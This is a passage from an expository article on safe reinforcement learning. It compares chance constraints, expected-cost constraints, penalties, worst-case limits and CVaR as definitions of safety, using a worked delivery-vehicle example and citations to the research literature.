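# Chance constraints as a definition of safety in sequential decision-making, compared with cost-based constraints

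## Background: decisions over time and limits on what a policy may do

Many systems, such as warehouse robots, self-driving cars and refinery production schedulers, act step by step without certainty about what each action will lead to. Sequential decision-making under uncertainty is the study of how they should act. Calling such a system safe can mean that it does little harm on average, that it rarely fails, or that it never fails. A *chance constraint* makes "rarely" exact by requiring that the probability of failure be at most δ, a number the designer picks, such as one in a thousand. The main alternative is a cost-based constraint, which limits the average, or expected, total of a numerical cost that the designer attaches to harmful steps.

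### A vehicle that can crash

The standard model of decisions over time is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. In an invented example, a delivery vehicle has ten stretches of road ahead of it. Before each stretch, the vehicle is in some *state* s, either at a particular junction or crashed. It then takes an *action* a, which is to drive fast, drive slowly, or wait. The next state is s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), which depends only on the present state and action. A fast stretch ends in a crash with probability 0.02 and a slow one with probability 0.001, and a crashed vehicle stays crashed.

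A *policy* π is a rule that gives the action, or the probabilities of the actions, at each point. One complete run under a policy is a *trajectory* τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …), and the number of steps in it is the *horizon* H, here 10. Each step earns a *reward* r(s, a), a number that scores performance. Let it be 10 points for a fast stretch, 6 for a slow one (even if the stretch ends badly), and nothing for waiting or for sitting wrecked by the roadside. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over the trajectory:

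R(τ) = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

The *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a point earned on the tenth step counts as 0.39 of a point. The vehicle example uses γ = 1, so rewards count equally at every step. The same policy gives different returns on different runs, so the usual aim is to maximise the expected return E[R(τ)], the average over all trajectories the policy can produce.

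For the vehicle the arithmetic is short. A policy of always driving fast gets through ten stretches with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. It crashes in 18% of runs and has an expected return of 91.5 points. Always driving slowly leads to a crash in just under 1% of runs and earns 59.7. No policy earns more than driving fast throughout, so an optimiser with nothing but the reward to go on will settle there. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the point in general: maximising long-run reward does not necessarily avoid rare but large losses. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system finds its policy by acting and observing the rewards.)

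### Three requirements

The designer tracks harm with a second number per step, the *cost* c(s, a), which is separate from the reward. For the vehicle, it could be the repair bill, which is zero on most steps, a few hundred dollars for a scrape, and 20,000 dollars for a crash. The total cost over a trajectory τ is C(τ). The cost can have its own discount factor, but a plain sum is the easiest to interpret. A *constrained MDP*, or CMDP, is the problem of finding the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected total cost is at most a limit d.

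A limit on probability needs something else, a *failure event* F, which is the set of trajectories that count as unsafe. The vehicle's F contains every trajectory that enters the crashed state at any step. With C and F in hand, the three meanings of "safe" look like this:

| Requirement | Condition on the policy | For the delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on expected cost | E[C(τ)] ≤ d | The repair bill per run averages at most d |
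| Chance constraint | Pr[τ ∈ F] ≤ δ | At most a fraction δ of runs include a crash |
| Almost-sure constraint | Pr[τ ∈ F] = 0 | The probability of a crash is zero |

The limit on expected cost applies to the long-run average, regardless of the mix of large and small harms that produces it. If d is 400 dollars, a policy that crashes once in every fifty runs meets the limit, and so does a policy that causes a 400-dollar scrape on every run.

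A chance constraint limits the fraction of trajectories that are in F, however severe each failure is. At δ = 0.01 the vehicle may drive slowly all the way, but a plan that is certain to include even one fast stretch exceeds the limit. The version in the table is a *joint* chance constraint, because it covers any failure in the whole trajectory. A *stage-wise* chance constraint puts a separate limit on the probability of crashing at each step. The difference is large over a long run. A stage-wise limit of 0.02 permits fast driving all day, which gives an 18% chance of a crash by the end.

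The almost-sure constraint is a worst-case requirement, because it must hold for all random outcomes except a set with probability zero. Even slow driving carries a small risk, so this vehicle can meet the constraint only by staying at the depot and earning nothing. Other systems can meet it and still do useful work, such as a robot that can complete its task without ever coming near a ledge.

The policies that a constraint allows are its *feasible set*, and the optimiser searches this set for the policy with the highest expected return. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) write every such problem as maximising expected return subject to f(π) ≤ 0, where only the function f changes. For a chance constraint, f is the failure probability minus δ, and for a CMDP, it is the expected total cost minus d. They count seven common choices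 of f, and the table shows the three main types.

### Where the limits come from

Chance constraints originated in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958), which addresses how to schedule heating oil production when weather and demand are uncertain, storage is limited and the producer has to maintain minimum supplies. Making enough oil for every conceivable winter would be too expensive, and might exceed what a refinery can produce. A workable compromise is to limit the probability of running short.

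Charnes and Cooper then gave the approach its name and a general form in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959). It was a method for sequential decisions from the start. To find optimal decision rules for planning over time, they first found the best probability distributions, then found rules of a prescribed form that came as close to those distributions as possible. Their *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) described the idea as permitting violations up to specified probability limits, and gave conditions under which a problem with random data becomes deterministic. In *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints* (1965), Miller and Wagner restricted the joint probability of several random conditions.

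The constrained MDP developed separately. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces it to a chapter on "problems with constraints" in Derman's 1970 book on Markovian decision processes. Beutler and Ross (1985), in *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint*, studied a version close to the modern one, in which each step earns a reward and incurs a cost, and the controller maximises the long-run average reward under a hard limit on the long-run average cost. Later work usually cites Altman's book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), in which a single controller has several objectives, such as short delays, few losses and high throughput, and minimises one cost subject to inequality constraints on the others.

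Reinforcement learning researchers mainly adopted the CMDP. Wachi and colleagues describe the limit on expected total cost as one of the most popular formulations. They explain that expected cost has the same mathematical structure as expected return, so a designer can combine the two in a weighted sum and reuse methods that already work for return. They call the joint chance constraint "quite challenging" to solve directly and find that it is studied mostly in control theory, usually with approximations or extra assumptions. The popularity of expected cost is therefore not in itself evidence that designers want to limit an average.

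### How García and Fernández sorted the field

García and Fernández divide safe reinforcement learning methods into two branches in their 2015 survey, and this classification is still common. One branch changes how a system explores while it is learning, for example by letting a teacher step in with advice. The other changes what the system optimises, and they sort these optimisation criteria into four groups.

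The *constrained* criterion maximises expected return within a set of allowable policies, also called the feasible set. Examples of constraints include a minimum expected return, a maximum variance of the return, and a requirement that the system be able to get back to its initial state with a probability the user specifies.

The *worst-case* criterion ranks policies by their worst return. García and Fernández borrow an example from Heger in which one policy has an expected return of 311 + 2γ but can fall to 44 + 2γ, while another always gets 310 + 2γ. Maximising expected return selects the first policy, which is better by only one point on average, whereas the worst-case criterion selects the second. When the transition probabilities are uncertain, a related version takes the worst case over a set of models instead. The usual complaint is that worst-case criteria are too cautious, because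 an event can determine the choice of policy however unlikely it is.

A *risk-sensitive* criterion combines return and risk in one objective, for instance E[R] − βω, where ω measures the risk and β sets its weight. Often ω is the variance of the return, which is a poor measure of danger because it penalises unexpectedly high returns as well as low ones, and a low-variance policy can still be very risky. Geibel and Wysotzki instead used the probability of ending in an error state. The remaining group, *other* criteria, includes measures from finance such as value-at-risk, a loss level that outcomes exceed only with a chosen small probability.

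Two of these labels are easy to misread. Geibel and Wysotzki's quantity is the failure probability, but as a penalty it is traded against return with no limit set on it, so it is not a chance constraint. The worst-case criterion concerns the worst *return*, which need not involve a failure. The delivery vehicle scores a full 100 points on a run where it drives fast and crashes on the last stretch, and zero on a run where it never leaves the depot, so the run with the crash has the higher return.

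### Why keep safety out of the reward

An obvious alternative to constraining the policy is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever something goes wrong. This sometimes works. García and Fernández mention a 2009 helicopter-control competition in which crashes carried catastrophic negative rewards, so the entrant with the highest score must also have kept crashes down. The idea behind this approach is Rich Sutton's "reward hypothesis". The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives one reading of it, that a single reward function is enough for any problem an intelligent agent has to solve.

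A penalty is measured in the same units as the reward, so it has to be set relative to all the other rewards and penalties. Suppose the vehicle's operator deducts 250 points for a crash. The best policy is then to drive slowly throughout, which leads to a crash in just under 1% of runs. If the operator's rates double, so that a fast stretch earns 20 points and a slow one 12, the best policy is to drive fast throughout, and the crash probability rises to 18%, even though the road and the vehicle are the same. The operator could raise the penalty, but would have to notice the problem first. A chance constraint with δ = 0.01 would have allowed the same policies before and after the change in rates.

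A fixed penalty can also be unable to produce the right policy at any price. The 2020 post has a small example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts. Moving from left to right earns 1 point of reward and takes 1 point off a separate safety score; staying on the left changes neither. Runs that begin on the right earn 1 point on both. The constraint is that the average safety score must not drop below zero. If three-quarters of runs begin on the left, the best permitted policy stays there with probability 2/3, for an average reward of 0.5. Now try to get this from one merged reward, with a weight λ on safety, so that a move to the right is worth 1 − λ. Below λ = 1 the optimiser always moves and breaks the constraint. Above λ = 1 it never moves, and the average reward falls to 0.25. At exactly 1 all policies tie, and nothing in the merged reward favours the one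 that the designer was after. (That policy acts partly at random, which may be hard to defend in a self-driving car, and the post raises this difficulty too.)

A simpler argument for measuring safety separately from other goals is that people already think this way. An autonomous car's software has to balance safety, efficiency and comfort, and it is easier to write these down as several objectives than to decide how much of one to trade for another. A limit still needs a value, and García and Fernández list the choice of threshold as a main drawback of the constrained approach, since a bad choice makes the constraint too permissive or too strict. But an engineer, a customer and a regulator can debate a limit such as "a crash in at most one run in a hundred" without first agreeing on how many points to deduct for a crash.

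A designer who sets a separate limit for safety must still decide which quantity to limit and where the cost comes from. One claim is that a limit on expected cost may not limit the probability of failure, so a system could stay within the limit and still fail more often than anyone intended. Another is that a cost derived from the reward does not separate safety from performance, because changing the reward then changes the feasible set, which is the set of policies that satisfy the constraint. A constraint avoids this problem if it is *reward-independent*, meaning that its feasible set stays the same under any change to the reward function that leaves the dynamics alone.

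Both claims matter to anyone who has to write a safety requirement or judge whether a system has met one. The designer first defines failure and chooses the kind of limit, then translates both into a form an algorithm can use. The designer then has to ask how an optimiser will exploit whatever the limit allows, before computing a policy and testing it.

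## Defining failure without using the reward

A designer who wants to limit the probability of failure must first define which runs count as failures. One way is to list events in the world, such as a vehicle hitting something or a server room overheating. Another is to count any run with a very low return. Crashes usually lower the return, but it also includes pay, fuel, delays and whatever the designer added to speed up learning. Under the second definition, changing any of these can turn a failure into a success even if the vehicle behaves exactly as before.

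Several authors have made parts of this argument. García and Fernández, in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014), set aside criteria based on the variance or worst value of the return because they attribute risk to the existence of unsafe states. Geibel and Wysotzki, in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2005), treat the probability of entering an error state as a second criterion, defined independently of the original value function (the expected return from each state). Massiani, Heim and colleagues, in *Safe Value Functions* (2021), argue that success and failure are separate concepts, since a controller can avoid failure forever without achieving anything.

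### The test

The argument generalizes to a test for any proposed constraint. The designer holds the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting states, horizon and numerical limits fixed, and compares the feasible set under the present reward r with the feasible set under a different reward r′. The constraint is reward-independent if the two sets match for every choice of r and r′. A single policy that is feasible under r and infeasible under r′ shows dependence. To show independence, it is enough that r appears nowhere in the constraint's definition, including inside the cost or the failure event.

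That last check is easy in the notation of Wachi and colleagues, who write a constrained problem as an ordinary MDP, which includes the reward, plus a separate "constraint tuple" that contains the safety data. For a joint chance constraint, the tuple contains only the set of unsafe states and the limit on the probability of entering it. The failure probability also depends on the MDP's transition probabilities, but not on the reward.

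A quick version of the test is to set every reward to zero. A vehicle that earns nothing can still crash, and each policy crashes exactly as often as before. If the constraint now allows every policy, or none, although it used to allow some and exclude others, it was relying on the reward. (A constraint could survive this one change and still fail under another, so a pass here is not proof.)

### Limits built from the return

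A designer might call any of the following five limits a safety constraint. R is the return, and v, w, b and δ are fixed numbers, with w negative and b positive.

| Limit | Condition on the policy | With every reward set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of return | Var[R] ≤ v | Every policy is feasible |
| Worst-case return | R ≥ w on every possible run | Every policy is feasible |
| Probability of a low return | Pr[R < w] ≤ δ | Every policy is feasible |
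| Floor on expected return | E[R] ≥ b | No policy is feasible |
| No "fatal" step | The reward at each step is at least w | Every policy is feasible |

All five fail, though less artificial changes to the reward are more instructive.

Tamar and colleagues used a limit on variance in 2012. Wachi and colleagues note that such a limit is particularly useful in finance, where variance is related to the Sharpe ratio, the ratio of expected profit to its standard deviation. If safety is defined this way, a policy that crashes on every run and always scores −100 counts as safe under any limit, because its variance is zero. Whether a policy meets the limit also depends on the scale of the reward. A policy that earns 0 or 10 points with equal probability has a variance of 25, which meets a limit of 50. Doubling the points raises the variance to 100, and the same policy then exceeds the limit.

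Heger's 1994 worst-case criterion ranks policies without setting a limit, so we must add one before the test applies. Suppose the worst return must be at least −20, and the operator deducts 100 points for a crash. A run that earns 60 points and then crashes has a return of −40, which violates the limit. If the reward for every run rises by 30 points, the same run has a return of −10, which satisfies it. If this run is a policy's worst outcome, the increase changes the policy from infeasible to feasible.

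The same two numbers are a bigger problem in the third row, because Pr[R < w] ≤ δ is a chance constraint. Its failure event is the set of trajectories with a return below w. Suppose w = −20 and a policy crashes in 5% of runs, always after earning 60 points. The policy's failure probability is 5% before the raise and zero after it. With δ = 0.01, the constraint allows the policy after the raise, although the vehicle still crashes in 5% of runs. So limiting a probability does not make a constraint independent of the reward unless the failure event is also defined without the reward.

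If a pay change adds the same amount to every run, the designer can correct for it by adjusting the threshold. For example, if every run gets 30 extra points, moving w from −20 to 10 restores the original classification. This stops working when only some routes get the raise. Suppose a crash on a better-paid route has a return of −10, and an uneventful trip on another route, where the vehicle burns fuel and finds nobody at home, has a return of −15. Any threshold that counts the crash as a failure also counts the wasted trip as one.

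A floor on expected return can exclude the safer of two policies. In the ten-stretch example, a floor of 80 points allows the vehicle to drive fast throughout, which leads to a crash in 18% of runs, but forbids it to drive slowly throughout, which leads to a crash in just under 1%. If the reward rates double, slow driving earns about 119 points and becomes feasible. A constrained MDP imposes the same kind of floor if the designer sets the cost equal to the negative of the reward, because keeping E[−R] below a limit is the same as keeping E[R] above the negative of that limit.

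The definition in the last row counts a single transition as fatal if its reward is below a threshold. With the threshold at −50, a crash on a stretch that gives 10 points gets −90 and counts as fatal. A 50-point bonus for driving on a dangerous road raises the crash's reward to −40, so it no longer counts. A 70-point toll on a road that gives 10 points results in −60, which counts as fatal although nothing broke. The definition may well give the right answers for a single machine whose reward drops sharply only when something breaks, but a change to the reward can make those answers wrong.

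### Definitions that pass

The surest way to define failure without using the reward is to leave the reward out of the model. *EigenSafe* (2025), a method for assessing the safety of robots, starts from an MDP "without the reward term", which has only states, actions and transition probabilities. The designer chooses a set of allowable states, and a single failure state, K, represents every state outside it. The safety probability is the probability that the system has not reached K. Failure is permanent, so this probability never rises over time. *Reinforcement Learning with Bounded Risk* similarly defines risk as the probability of entering a fatal state and distinguishes this from the usual concern with variance.

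Setting limits on physical measurements is a good way to define failure without using the reward. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, give the examples of temperatures and pressures in a data centre's cooling system, the angles and torques of a robot's joints, and a car's distance from obstacles. Each has a limit in its own units, so an operator can change the cooling system's reward for saving electricity without changing the maximum temperature.

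Safety can also be defined by whether the system can return to its starting state, without listing forbidden states. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) take this approach in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. An experimenter recalls the robot at some time T, and the robot's policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy that takes it from wherever it then is to the starting state with probability at least δ. (Here δ is a minimum probability of success, so δ = 0.99 corresponds to a failure limit of 0.01.) One of their motivating examples is a robot helicopter learning to fly. It cannot recover from a crash, but under a δ-safe policy it can land with probability at least δ whenever the experiment ends.

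Moldovan and Abbeel use the reward only in the objective they maximise, so their definition passes the test. However, they treat the dynamics as unknown and average over a belief about them, and they allow rewards to carry information about the dynamics. For a system like this, the test must also keep the belief fixed.

Moldovan and Abbeel also show why banning particular states or actions may not be enough. In one of their small examples, two policies begin with the same action in the same state. One is safe at a level of 0.8, and the other is certain to end in a trap. The safety of that state and action therefore depends on what the policy does next. A failure event can account for this because it is a set of whole trajectories.

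A constrained MDP can also define failure without using the reward, if its cost is specified separately. In *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*, Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020) use only the costs to determine which policies are feasible, and the reward only to choose among those policies. The complaint that costs mix safety with performance therefore applies to costs built from the reward, not to expected-cost limits in general. Even with a separately specified cost, however, an expected-cost limit can allow too many failures. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that a constrained MDP with an auxiliary reward for safe behaviour does not guarantee that the system stays in its safe set with the required probability.

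The reward can also enter a cost by accident. Suppose the cost of a crash is 20,000 dollars for the repair plus 5,000 dollars in fares lost while the vehicle is in the workshop. If crashes are the only source of cost, a limit of 400 dollars per run allows a crash probability of 400/25,000, or 1.6%. If fares double, a crash costs 30,000 dollars and the limit allows only 1.3%. A policy that crashes in 1.5% of runs then becomes infeasible because fares rose. The operator may want this, but the cost no longer measures only harm.

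Failure can sometimes be defined in terms of money without using the reward. For an investment fund, running out of capital is a good failure event as long as capital is part of the state and changes with the market like any other part of the dynamics. The fund's managers can then change how they score profits, for instance by giving less weight to very large gains, without changing which trajectories end in ruin.

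If failure is defined without the reward, safety work can begin before anyone knows the reward. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a robot that has to cross a grid without running into a randomly moving janitor. Each move has a cost that depends on the floor surface, and the robot learns these costs only by moving. (This "cost" measures performance, so it acts as a reward with the sign reversed.) The designers know how the robot and the janitor move, so they can calculate in advance which behaviours keep the probability of a collision below the limit. They could not do this if safety depended on the unknown costs. The robot then learns which of the permitted behaviours has the lowest cost.

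Even then, the feasible set can be awkward to write down. In an example by Junges and colleagues, the probability of failure must not exceed 0.3, and the system chooses between two actions at each of two states. Only one of the four combinations is unsafe, with a failure probability of 0.36. Each action belongs to at least one safe combination, but a system that may choose freely at both states can still pick the unsafe one. Junges and colleagues therefore compute smaller sets of permitted actions in which every combination is within the limit, and repeat the process if the best policy in one set is not good enough.

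### The same limit can produce different behaviour

The set of feasible policies does not depend on the reward. The reward can still affect which of these policies the optimiser chooses, and therefore the probability of failure.

At the usual rates, the delivery vehicle with δ = 0.01 can drive slowly all the way and crash in just under 1% of runs. If fares fall below the price of fuel, its best policy is to stay at the depot, and the crash probability is zero. The constraint allows the same policies in both cases, but the reward influences how much of the permitted failure probability the vehicle uses, and some rewards even make failed runs profitable. Commercial pressure can therefore still affect safety under a "reward-independent" constraint, which guarantees a regulator only that the probability of failure stays within δ.

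A penalty in the reward does not define a feasible set, because it lowers the return of policies that incur it without excluding them. It may still lead to the same behaviour under many different rewards, and the best case for penalties rests on results that show this.

### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose a designer maximises E[R] − λ Pr[τ ∈ F], where F is a physical event such as a crash and λ is the penalty. With λ = 100, a route that adds 0.05 to the failure probability incurs a penalty of 5 points. The best policy avoids the route if it gains 4 points of reward and uses it if it gains 6. The definition of a crash doesn't use the reward, but the probability of crashing that the best policy accepts still depends on it. *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* states that the weight λ "trades-off optimality and safety".

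A larger penalty gives more protection than this small example suggests. For the vehicle with ten stretches of road, driving fast on the last stretch earns 4 more points than driving slowly and adds 0.019 to the crash probability, so it is better only if the penalty is below about 211 points. Driving slowly is better than waiting as long as the penalty is below 6,000. Working backwards through the earlier stretches shows that the best policy is to drive slowly throughout for any penalty between these two numbers. A penalty of 250 was only just large enough, which is why doubling the rates made it too small. With a penalty of 1,000, the rates could more than quadruple without any change in behaviour.

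Massiani and colleagues prove a stronger result for systems without randomness. They start with a set of failure states. The states from which the system can avoid failure for ever form the *viability kernel*. A car heading for a wall may already be outside the kernel because it can't brake in time. The designer subtracts a penalty p when the system reaches a failure state and maximises the resulting return. They prove that, for every p above a finite threshold p*, every optimal controller is safe from every state in the viability kernel and is as good as the best controller that treats safety as a hard constraint.

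The proof needs an upper limit T on the number of steps between leaving the viability kernel and failing. With this, a large enough penalty makes every state outside the kernel less attractive than every state inside it. For systems that move in discrete steps, the threshold is

p* = [A(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + B/γ − V] / γ^T

Here A is the highest reward per step available once failure has become unavoidable, so the first term is an upper limit on the return from that point on. V is the best return that a safe controller can get from the kernel state where that return is lowest. B corrects for the step on which the system leaves the kernel. It is the highest reward for a move that leaves the kernel minus the lowest reward for a move that stays inside. Dividing by γ^T compensates for discounting, which shrinks a penalty that arrives late. For a failure ten steps away, this multiplies the required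 penalty by 2.9 if γ = 0.9 and by 165 if γ = 0.6.

A, B and V all depend on the reward, so the necessary penalty does too. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified satellite that fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range. They keep the dynamics and failure states the same and change only the reward. When they reward the satellite only for reaching its target state, any penalty above zero is enough. When they reward it for being near the target altitude at any speed, making every part of the solution safe requires a penalty of 111, although the reward is never more than 1 per step. A third reward, which discourages high speeds and use of the thruster, requires at least 136. A designer who knows in advance how large the rewards can get could pick one penalty that keeps the behaviour safe for all of them.

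This result does not carry over to a chance constraint with δ above zero. In the left-and-right example from *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, no fixed penalty singled out the right policy, because all the policies tied at the critical penalty. Massiani and colleagues give an example with the same problem, in which the designer can tolerate a dangerous action with probability 0.1. Only a penalty of exactly 10 makes it optimal to take the action with that probability, and at that penalty every other probability is also optimal, including always taking the dangerous action. They conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk. They expect their theorem to extend to noisy systems that can still guarantee safety, and suggest a limit on risk for systems that cannot. They say it is an open question whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network only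 approximates the optimal controller.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, do allow randomness. They study tasks that run without discounting until the system reaches an end state, and some of the end states are unsafe. Their *Minmax penalty*, which is a threshold for the reward on reaching an unsafe end state, is

min{R_min, (R_min − R_max) D/C}

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest rewards per step. D is the longest expected time to reach an end state, over all starting points and all policies that are sure to finish. C measures how much the choice of policy matters: for each pair of policies, take the largest difference, over all states, in their probabilities of ending safely, and C is the smallest of these values. Their theorem is that any reward below the threshold gives an optimal policy that is safe whatever the task rewards are.

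"Whatever the task rewards are" means any rewards between R_min and R_max. If rewards run from −1 to 10, D is 50 steps and C is 0.1, the threshold is −5,500. Raising the top reward to 20 lowers the threshold to −10,500. The theorem also requires C to be above zero. Read literally, this rules out any environment where two different policies are equally safe from every state, which could happen if there are two clear paths to the same goal. A policy is "safe" here if it has the *lowest possible* probability of reaching an unsafe state. Designers therefore can't choose to accept a 1% failure rate in return for a much faster robot. If they need a rate below 1%, they also have no assurance that the lowest possible rate meets that requirement.

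Nangue Tasse and colleagues' algorithm estimates the penalty during training, because computing C and D would require knowing about every policy. It bases the estimate on the highest and lowest values observed so far, and increases the penalty as that range widens. This is a reasonable way to get steady behaviour from a definition that depends on the reward, since the penalty adjusts to the reward automatically.

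The experimental evidence on penalties is mixed, partly because researchers want different things from them. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark on Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, in which penalty methods found controllers that satisfied the constraints and outperformed a well-known constrained algorithm. Dalal and colleagues report that penalties failed on their tasks, but they also wanted no violations during training, and a system has to violate a constraint often enough for a penalty to affect what it learns. Their alternative is a layer that corrects each action before the system takes it, using a model of how actions change the safety measurements. They first train this model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Some of these episodes can end in a violation, so the record of zero violations excludes this stage.

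### If the reward already covers everything

A more basic objection to separating safety from reward is that the reward may already include the harm of failure. Suppose 100 points is the full harm of a failure, in the same units as everything else anyone cares about. Then a route that gains 6 points and adds 0.05 to the failure probability is worth taking, because it is 1 point better on average, and a constraint that forbids it gives up that point on average. On this view, return-based definitions of safety are not flawed for changing with the reward, since a change in the reward reflects a change in what matters.

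Nangue Tasse and colleagues appeal to the reward hypothesis and argue that designers should improve the reward function rather than add a separate cost, because a cost can be as hard to specify as a reward and gives the designer a second number to get right.

The arithmetic is correct, so the dispute is about whether any reward used in practice is that complete. Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, find four meanings of "safe" in the literature: consistent performance, keeping to constraints, having an objective that matches the true one, and accepting human intervention. The case for a single reward depends on the third already being met. But Massiani and colleagues observe that designers commonly replace the task's reward with a stand-in that is easier to optimise, and that penalties become critical when the stand-in is poor. For example, a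 designer might add 30 points per run to speed up learning without having decided that crashes matter less.

A failure event can be incomplete in the same way. If the vehicle's F covers collisions with cars but leaves out cyclists, no limit on its probability will protect cyclists. A failure event is still easier to write than a complete reward because each run needs only a yes or no rather than a numerical score, although for some systems even the yes or no has to come from a model of human judgements. *EigenSafe* does not distinguish between kinds of failure, and the drawback of such a definition is that a scraped bumper and a fatal collision count the same unless the designer gives them separate events and limits.

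It also matters who bears the harm. The owners of an investment fund gain from high returns and lose from low ones, so a limit on variance, or on the probability of a low return, reasonably captures their concern. A cyclist gets no share of the delivery company's fares, so she has no reason to accept a definition under which hitting her doesn't count as a failure if the fares are high enough.

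## Choosing between a limit on average cost, on failure probability and on the worst case

With a definition of failure that doesn't depend on the reward, the designer can tell which runs are bad, but must still decide how many bad runs are acceptable and whether one terrible run is worse than ten slightly bad ones. The designer does this by choosing a type of limit, and different types can lead the same vehicle to take different roads.

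### Three routes

Suppose the delivery vehicle must take one of three routes. Costs are in hundreds of dollars of damage. Route A is a rough track that always causes wear costing 1. Route B is a mountain road with a 1% chance of an accident that costs 50. Route C goes through narrow streets, with a 10% chance of a collision that costs 6.

| Route | Reward | Expected cost | Probability of a cost above 5 | Highest possible cost | Average cost in the worst 5% of runs |
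|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 50 | 10 |
| C | 12 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 6 |

The last column is the *conditional value-at-risk*, or CVaR, at the 5% level, which is the average cost of the worst 5% of runs. On route B, these are the 1% with an accident and another 4% with zero cost, so the average is 50/5, or 10. On route C, they are all collisions, and the average is 6.

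The designer sets one limit, and the optimiser takes the allowed route with the highest reward.

| Limit | Allowed routes | Selected route |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.75 | B and C | C |
| Probability at most 0.05 of a cost above 5 | A and B | B |
| Cost never above 5 | A | A |
| CVaR over the worst 5% at most 7 | A and C | C |

The expected-cost limit excludes the only route with no accidents and allows the one with the worst accident. Over 1,000 trips, route A costs 1,000 units, route B about 500 and route C about 600. If the company pays for all the damage and nothing else matters, it is right to rank the routes by these totals. But route B's expected cost per trip would still be 0.5 if an accident there cost 5,000 units and had a probability of 1 in 10,000. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, give such rare, very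 costly runs as the reason to limit probabilities instead. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, ask whether a passenger would be happy to hear that a self-driving car doesn't crash on average.

The chance constraint has the opposite problem, because it counts only whether the cost is above 5. It would still allow route B if the accident cost 5,000 units with the same 1% probability. It excludes route C because its collisions cost 6, but if they cost 5, route C would pass with a failure probability of zero. Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example with two controllers. One has costs of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The other has costs of 1, 1.99 and 10 billion with the same probabilities. If the designer ranks them by the lowest cost that each exceeds in at most 30% of runs, the second ranks higher, with 1.99 against 2.

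The worst-case limit would exclude route B even if the accident happened once in a trillion trips.

A designer who wants to use chance constraints but also limit severity can set several. For example, the designer could require the probability of a cost above 5 to be at most 0.05, and the probability of a cost above 40 to be at most 0.001. Together these limits allow only route A. Lu and Yi's version of the problem allows any number of such limits, each with its own cost function, budget and probability. Combining different types of limit is not always as helpful. The expected-cost limit and the original chance constraint together allow only route B, whose accident has the highest cost.

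### Averaging over the worst runs

CVaR is the usual compromise for a designer who cares about both how often failures happen and how bad they are. Its definition starts from the *value-at-risk*, VaR, which is the smallest cost z that the total cost Z exceeds with probability at most α. The chance constraint in the example is the same as the requirement that VaR at the 5% level be at most 5. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, define CVaR as

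CVaR_α(Z) = min over w of { w + E[max(Z − w, 0)]/α }

For route B, the minimum is at w = 0, which gives 0.5/0.05 = 10. For route C, it is at w = 6, where the second term is zero. The common shortcut of averaging all costs at or above the VaR fails when many runs have exactly the same cost. Route B's VaR at the 5% level is zero, so the shortcut averages over every run and gives 0.5 instead of 10.

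CVaR equals the expected cost at α = 1 and approaches the highest possible cost as α approaches zero. Route B has a lower expected cost than route C, but a higher CVaR once α is below about 0.083.

Majumdar and Pavone prefer CVaR to VaR for robots and propose six properties that any sensible measure of risk should have. They explain these by imagining an agency that makes each robot's owner put down a deposit to cover possible damage. One of the properties, subadditivity, requires the deposit for two robots to be no more than the sum of their separate deposits. CVaR, the expected cost and the worst case have all six properties, but VaR lacks subadditivity. For example, if each of two independent robots has a 4% chance of an accident that costs 50, each has a VaR of zero at the 5% level. Together they have a 7.84% chance of at least one accident, so the VaR of their combined cost is 50.

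This is a defect in a method for setting deposits. It is less clearly a defect in a safety limit, because two robots are more likely than one to have an accident. A fleet can therefore exceed a limit that each of its robots meets.

Majumdar and Pavone also accept that chance constraints suit yes-or-no events such as collisions. CVaR adds nothing for these events. If a failure costs 1 and anything else costs 0, a failure probability p no greater than α gives a CVaR of p/α. Limiting CVaR to 0.2 at the 5% level is therefore the same as limiting p to 0.01, which is a chance constraint. CVaR is useful when failures differ in severity and the designer can compare them on one scale, which requires deciding, for example, how many scraped doors are as bad as a broken leg.

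CVaR has other drawbacks:

- **It ignores the better runs.** A route that always costs 6 has the same CVaR as route C at the 5% level, although its expected cost is ten times as high. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) deals with this by finding the policies with the best CVaR and choosing the one with the lowest expected cost. In its experiments this reduced the expected cost on every task without making the CVaR worse.

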